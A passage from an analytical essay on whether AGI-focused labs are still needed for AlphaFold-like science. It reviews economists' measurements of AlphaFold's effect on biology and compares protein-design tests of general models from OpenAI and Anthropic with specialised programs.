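| Protein complexes | AlphaFold 3: trained model available to academics | Biohub's ESMFold2: free to all |
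| Drug binding | Isomorphic's IsoDDE: private | MIT's Boltz-2: open |
| DNA | DeepMind's AlphaGenome: open for research | Arc Institute's Evo 2: open |
| Weather | DeepMind's GraphCast: open code | European weather centre's AI model: open |

Organisations without an AGI aim have a serious program in all four fields, and their work on protein complexes is ahead of anything DeepMind has released. But some of them learned a lot from DeepMind. Boltz-2, for example, follows AlphaFold 3's general design. The programs in the right-hand column would therefore look weaker without the work in the middle one.

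The middle column also comes entirely from Alphabet. OpenAI has done some specialised work, including a small protein model it developed with the start-up Retro Biosciences in 2025, but nothing with AlphaFold's reach. Anthropic has mostly adapted its general models for scientists, and xAI has no comparable scientific tool. The forecast that general-AI labs will produce more tools like AlphaFold is therefore a forecast about DeepMind. Hassabis, who started the protein work, no longer runs DeepMind day to day.

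### Crowding out, or a better way to do science

One explanation for the change at DeepMind is that competition over AGI is drawing resources away from narrow science. Code Strike is the best evidence. Google moved a Nobel laureate in protein prediction to coding, apparently because it was losing there. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes a laboratory with little spare capacity. By August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and one engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

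In the same account, employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were poaching them, they were frustrated at being behind, and they hoped to get rich from shares in companies that were about to go public. A protein scientist could have all of these motives without feeling that Google has neglected proteins, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the departures. Google said that people regularly move between technology companies.

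The other explanation is that general systems now serve science better than single-purpose programs, so a lab that cares about science should build general systems instead. Kohli says roughly this, and Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that AI models had "crossed the watershed moment" at which they became useful assistants in high-level research. A good research assistant might help with thousands of problems, rather than the one problem a single-purpose program addresses.

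Anthropic has also launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, and in April 2026 it paid $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees. The head of its life sciences division wants "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, according to The Next Web. Jumper may therefore be returning to biology, this time through a general model, although neither he nor Anthropic said what he would do there.

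Jeff Dean's departure from Google gives some support to both explanations. Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Oriol Vinyals, a co-author of the AlphaFold 2 paper, joined him. They were free to pick one scientific problem but chose to automate research in general. But Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company they could make decisions that were not in its purest financial interests, which suggests that Google's commercial needs had been a constraint.

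The explanations are compatible, and some probably matter more at one company than another. General systems can't be the reason for what Meta did in 2023, because no chatbot of that time could replace a protein-structure program. They are a more plausible reason for DeepMind's change in 2026, when AI agents could do much more. Code Strike still looks mainly like a response to competitors, though better coding agents would also help scientists.

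The right explanation matters to a government considering a tool-only rule. If the race to build general AI is crowding out narrow science, a rule that slowed the race might free some researchers to build more tools like AlphaFold, as long as someone funded them. If general systems now do more for science than narrow tools, the rule would deprive scientists of their most useful tool.

Figures on how DeepMind divides its staff and computing power would help to settle the matter, but it hasn't published them. If the AI race is crowding out science, science's share should have fallen as the race intensified. If DeepMind has only changed its methods, that share should have held steady while the work moved from specialised models to Gemini. Its list of new assignments is mixed evidence, because enzyme design, fusion and genomics are still science, but "projects built around Gemini" could be almost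 anything.

Another test is to give a general system and a specialised team the same budget and the same scientific problem. Researchers would need to interpret the result carefully, because the general system might do well by running a specialised program. For example, if Gemini answers a question about a protein by calling AlphaFold, scientists still need somebody to build AlphaFold's successor.

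It would also help to know which projects the labs turn down. If competition is the main cause, the labs should be rejecting problems that pass Hassabis's three tests, and outsiders should be solving some of them with specialised models. If general systems are better, outsiders who keep using specialised models should start to fall behind. That had not happened in protein science by mid-2026. The year's biggest advances in the field to that point were IsoDDE and ESMFold2, both specialised models built outside the labs pursuing AGI.

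## Whether AlphaFold shows that general AI can do science

Hassabis and his colleagues make two claims when they call AlphaFold a proof of concept. The first is that protein folding was a root-node problem, so solving it opened up other research. The second is that AI can do the same for the rest of science, and this claim now covers general systems as well as specialised ones. Economists have begun to measure AlphaFold's effect on biology, and since 2025 companies have tested general models directly on scientific problems.

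### What AlphaFold changed in biology

The most useful measurements come from the economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. They used the fact that biologists learned much more about some proteins than others from AlphaFold's predictions. When DeepMind released the first large batch in July 2021, about 8% of the proteins in a widely used catalogue already had a measured structure, so predictions for those proteins added little. For most of the rest, the prediction was the first structure anyone had.

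Hill and Stein counted papers on 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that simply reported a structure. They then compared how fast research grew on "unsolved" proteins, which had no measured structure before AlphaFold, and on "solved" ones:

relative increase = (unsolved after / unsolved before) / (solved after / solved before) − 1

Suppose papers on solved proteins rise from 100 a year to 110, and papers on unsolved proteins rise from 50 to 66. The growth factors are 1.10 and 1.32. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so papers on unsolved proteins increase by 20% relative to papers on solved ones.

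The actual increase was 16–25%, depending on how papers about several proteins were counted, and it had reached 35–40% by 2024. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before AlphaFold, which makes it more likely that AlphaFold caused the difference. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold.

The 20% rise is relative to papers on solved proteins, so it can't show whether biologists did more research overall. If papers on solved proteins fell from 100 to 90 while papers on unsolved ones rose from 50 to 54, the relative rise would still be 20%, but the total would have dropped from 150 to 144. Biologists had written 9 to 18 times as many papers about the average solved protein as about the average unsolved one, so even if none of the new work replaced other research, a 20% rise for unsolved proteins would add only about 8–11% to the total.

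AlphaFold has not reduced laboratory work. Biologists have deposited measured structures at about the same rate since 2021, partly because predictions still contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison which found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places with very high confidence are meaningfully out of position.

AlphaFold has made the laboratory work easier, though. To turn X-ray measurements into a structure, crystallographers usually start from a similar structure that someone has already solved. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar structure in the archive than for other proteins. The gap is now less than ten points, and when they use the shortcut on such proteins, they start from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

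The steady rate of deposits seems to conflict with Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which analysed 5 million publications and found that AlphaFold's users submit over 40% more new structures. Both can be true if the busiest laboratories were the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite a study suggesting that they were. Some of the 40% difference would then exist because AlphaFold's users were already submitting more structures before they adopted it.

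Protein folding therefore looks like a root-node problem, though a less dramatic one than the term suggests. Solving it drew biologists towards proteins they had neglected in research on protein functions, interactions and roles in disease. DeepMind has also built directly on AlphaFold with AlphaMissense, a program that predicts which single changes to a protein are likely to cause disease.

### No approved drug so far

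No regulator appears to have approved a drug whose discovery began with an AlphaFold prediction. Hill and Stein wrote in April 2026 that it was too early to expect such drugs on the market, or even in clinical trials. New drugs often take more than ten years to reach patients, and AlphaFold 2 has been public for just over five, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence against it.

In 2023 researchers at Insilico Medicine and the University of Toronto reported using a structure predicted by AlphaFold to find a molecule that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. This took them 30 days, and they made only seven compounds. Google DeepMind (2025) says AlphaFold 2 helped reveal the structure of apoB100, the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which biologists had been unable to determine for decades. The structure could help chemists design heart drugs, but it has not yet led to a treatment.

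To look for a broader effect, Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether potential drugs act on particular proteins. They found no significant shift towards the unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and the data leaves out most of what drug companies do in private, so they could have missed a real effect.

If there is no effect yet, it is most likely because a company needs to know more than a protein's shape before it spends money on a drug. It needs good evidence that blocking or activating the protein would help patients, and getting that evidence usually takes years of experiments on cells and animals. There are plenty of proteins left to try. By one estimate, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

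So far, this fits Barnett's view of AlphaFold as a small prize, at least for medicine. But the number of papers linking the unsolved proteins to disease rose sharply in 2024, and such research has to come before drug development. If drug tests on these proteins have not risen by the early 2030s, it will be much harder to argue that the lack of known structures was the main bottleneck.

### From a fixed question to open-ended research

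AlphaFold's success is good evidence that AI can solve other problems that resemble protein folding. DeepMind had a question that biologists had already posed, a large, clean archive of known protein structures, and a score that showed whether each new idea had worked. Most research lacks at least one of these, so scientists also have to decide which questions are worth asking, collect new data, or judge results that can't be scored by a formula.

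AlphaFold alone is a weak basis for a forecast about general AI, because it can only predict structures and is not an early version of a general scientist. Similarly, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it was reasonable to expect that computers would win at other board games, but not that they would soon be able to drive.

DeepMind's work on materials shows what can happen when the score is less reliable. In his 2026 essay, Kohli describes GNoME, a specialised program that proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. He estimates that this was worth 800 years of scientific progress, but accepts that chemists must still make and test the most promising ones. Predicted stability is a clear score, but it doesn't measure whether a material is useful. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University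 of California, Santa Barbara, examined the proposals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

Kohli thinks science is moving from specialist models to agents, which he describes as more general and capable of open-ended exploration. He expects AI to enable dozens of Nobel-level breakthroughs within five years. But he also reports a "specification problem". Scientists have to state their questions to these agents very precisely, or the agents tend to find solutions that break unwritten assumptions. AlphaFold's users don't have this problem because they always ask it the same question.

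### OpenAI's protein-design test

The closest comparison with AlphaFold is a test OpenAI published on 24 November 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. In the main experiment, OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design minibinders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a protein, so finding something that binds is an early step towards a drug.

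The five targets were human proteins, and existing drugs act on four of them. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning about each target and writing ordinary code. A specialised program, SolubleMPNN, then chose amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes. Two other programs, MIT's Boltz-2 and Biohub's ESMFold2, helped select which designs to make, and the company Onava made and tested them.

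Of the 322 designs tested, 35 showed evidence of binding, or 10.9%. Every target had at least one success, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that they were uneven:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% that David Baker's group originally reported for RFdiffusion, its specialised program for designing protein shapes. The comparison is fairer than it may look, because Baker's group also used other programs to choose sequences and filter the designs, with AlphaFold 2 as one of the filters.

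Three of OpenAI's targets (PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA) were also among the five in the RFdiffusion paper, and GPT-6.2 had only nine successes on those three. If OpenAI tested about the same number of designs for each target, its success rate on these targets was under 5%. GPT-6.2, a general model, seems to have done worse than RFdiffusion, a specialised model from 2023, though the exact gap is uncertain because the laboratories may have used different standards for binding. Biohub's small designs, made with ESMFold2, bound far more often than GPT-6.2's, but they were tested on different targets.

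GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence for it. It redesigned the binding loops of nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies. This task is easier because the original antibody already binds and the model only has to preserve that binding.

Six years after AlphaFold 2, one of the world's most capable general models could not replace it without help. When OpenAI's best internal model predicted protein structures from sequences alone, its average TM score was 0.38, against 0.93 for ESMFold2. A score below 0.5 usually means that even the overall fold is wrong.

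OpenAI's results show that a general model can contribute to laboratory science in a field it was not built for. OpenAI has not shown that the proteins do anything useful once they bind. The 10.9% figure also does not isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, because the specialised programs wrote the sequences and removed weaker candidates. Researchers could isolate it by keeping those programs the same and comparing GPT-6.2's shapes with shapes from RFdiffusion.

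### General models that run specialised ones

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude publicly available protein-design programs and a large amount of computing power, then left it to run the programs, instead of asking it to design the shapes itself. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound.

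| Step | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the targets | Researchers | Researchers |
| Designing the shapes | GPT-6.2 | Specialised programs, run by Claude |
| Choosing the sequences | SolubleMPNN | Specialised programs, run by Claude |
| Selecting designs to make | Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 | Claude, with help from specialised programs |
| Making and testing them | Onava | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |
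| Designs that bound | 10.9% | 27% |

Claude chose where on each protein the designs should bind, combined several programs, and improved the designs over repeated rounds. This can take a human specialist weeks, but Claude worked in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. People approved its requests for access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific guidance after the initial prompt. That prompt was about 30,000 tokens long (roughly one or two short book chapters) and contained extensive advice on protein design.

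Anthropic says that a 10–15% success rate is typical for this kind of work, but it calculated that figure from a public database that includes designs made with other programs. Better programs and more computing may therefore explain much of Claude's higher rate. Claude's best result is more convincing, because its top design for a protein called RBX1 bound more tightly than the winner of a competition with 245 entries. But none of its 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface clearly bound.

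### New hypotheses and mathematical proofs

In both protein tests, researchers chose the problem. Scientists also set the goal for the AI co-scientist that Google launched in 2025, but the system proposes its own hypotheses. It uses several copies of Gemini to read the literature, suggest explanations and plan experiments. Kohli reports promising results from laboratory tests of its ideas about new uses for existing drugs, treatment targets and antibiotic resistance.

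In the best-known test, José Penadés's team at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The team had already found the answer but had not published it. In about two days, the co-scientist ranked the same answer first, which was that the DNA uses tails from several kinds of virus. The team had published part of the evidence in 2023, so the system had less to work out than some press coverage suggested. The hypothesis was still useful, and biologists had spent years reaching it.

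The co-scientist is fairly close to a tool by Karnofsky's test, because scientists decide which of its suggestions to pursue. It is also far more general than AlphaFold. Systems like this are hard to place in an argument that treats "tool" and "narrow" as the same thing.

General models have gone furthest in mathematics. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a specialised geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method from AlphaZero, so DeepMind's game-playing research did supply an important part of the technique here. A year later, a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 AI agents were solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems each month. They have since settled much more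 famous questions.

These problems have no collection of known answers for a model to learn from, and experts had failed for decades to solve some of them. But once a proof exists, mathematicians can check it, often by computer. Anthropic notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. So of AlphaFold's three advantages, general models still seem to depend most on a clear score. In biology, it may take months to learn whether a hypothesis was right, and a clinical trial takes years.

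### Rivals or complements

The results of 2025 and 2026 considerably strengthen the forward-looking case for general-AI labs. The prediction that general systems will do important science no longer has to rest on an analogy with AlphaFold, because general models have begun to do it. A government that banned such models would give up existing benefits as well as those Hassabis expects.

The recent protein tests don't show that AlphaFold needed an AGI lab. DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 in 2020, when no general model could have designed a protein or run a research program. If anything, the tests show general models relying on specialised ones. The programs OpenAI used came mostly from universities and a charity, and both ESMFold2 and Boltz-2 borrow from AlphaFold's published designs.

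How much science would lose under a tool-only regime depends partly on whether general models will replace specialised programs or complement them. If general models will eventually do the specialised programs' work better, a ban on them would leave scientists with the weaker technology. If each kind makes the other more useful, scientists under a ban would keep the specialised programs but need more time and expertise to use them.

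General models and specialised tools look like rivals in mathematics. Gemini overtook AlphaProof at the Olympiad after only a year, although Kohli says that the winning version of Gemini used some of what DeepMind had learned from AlphaProof. They show signs of rivalry in protein science too. OpenAI's latest internal model passed a computer-based test of protein design 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 also scored 93% on a test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, while a specialised program scored 50%. But OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised some of the answers, since the structures were public.

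For predicting structures, general models and specialised tools are complements at present. A language model learns a great deal of mathematics from text, but most of the detail about how a protein chain folds is in measured coordinates and millions of related sequences. A general model could also learn from that data. OpenAI has already used methods from its language models to train a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro, and found that larger versions trained on more data improved predictably. But even if a future general model can predict structures by itself, calling a small program that already does it well may be cheaper.
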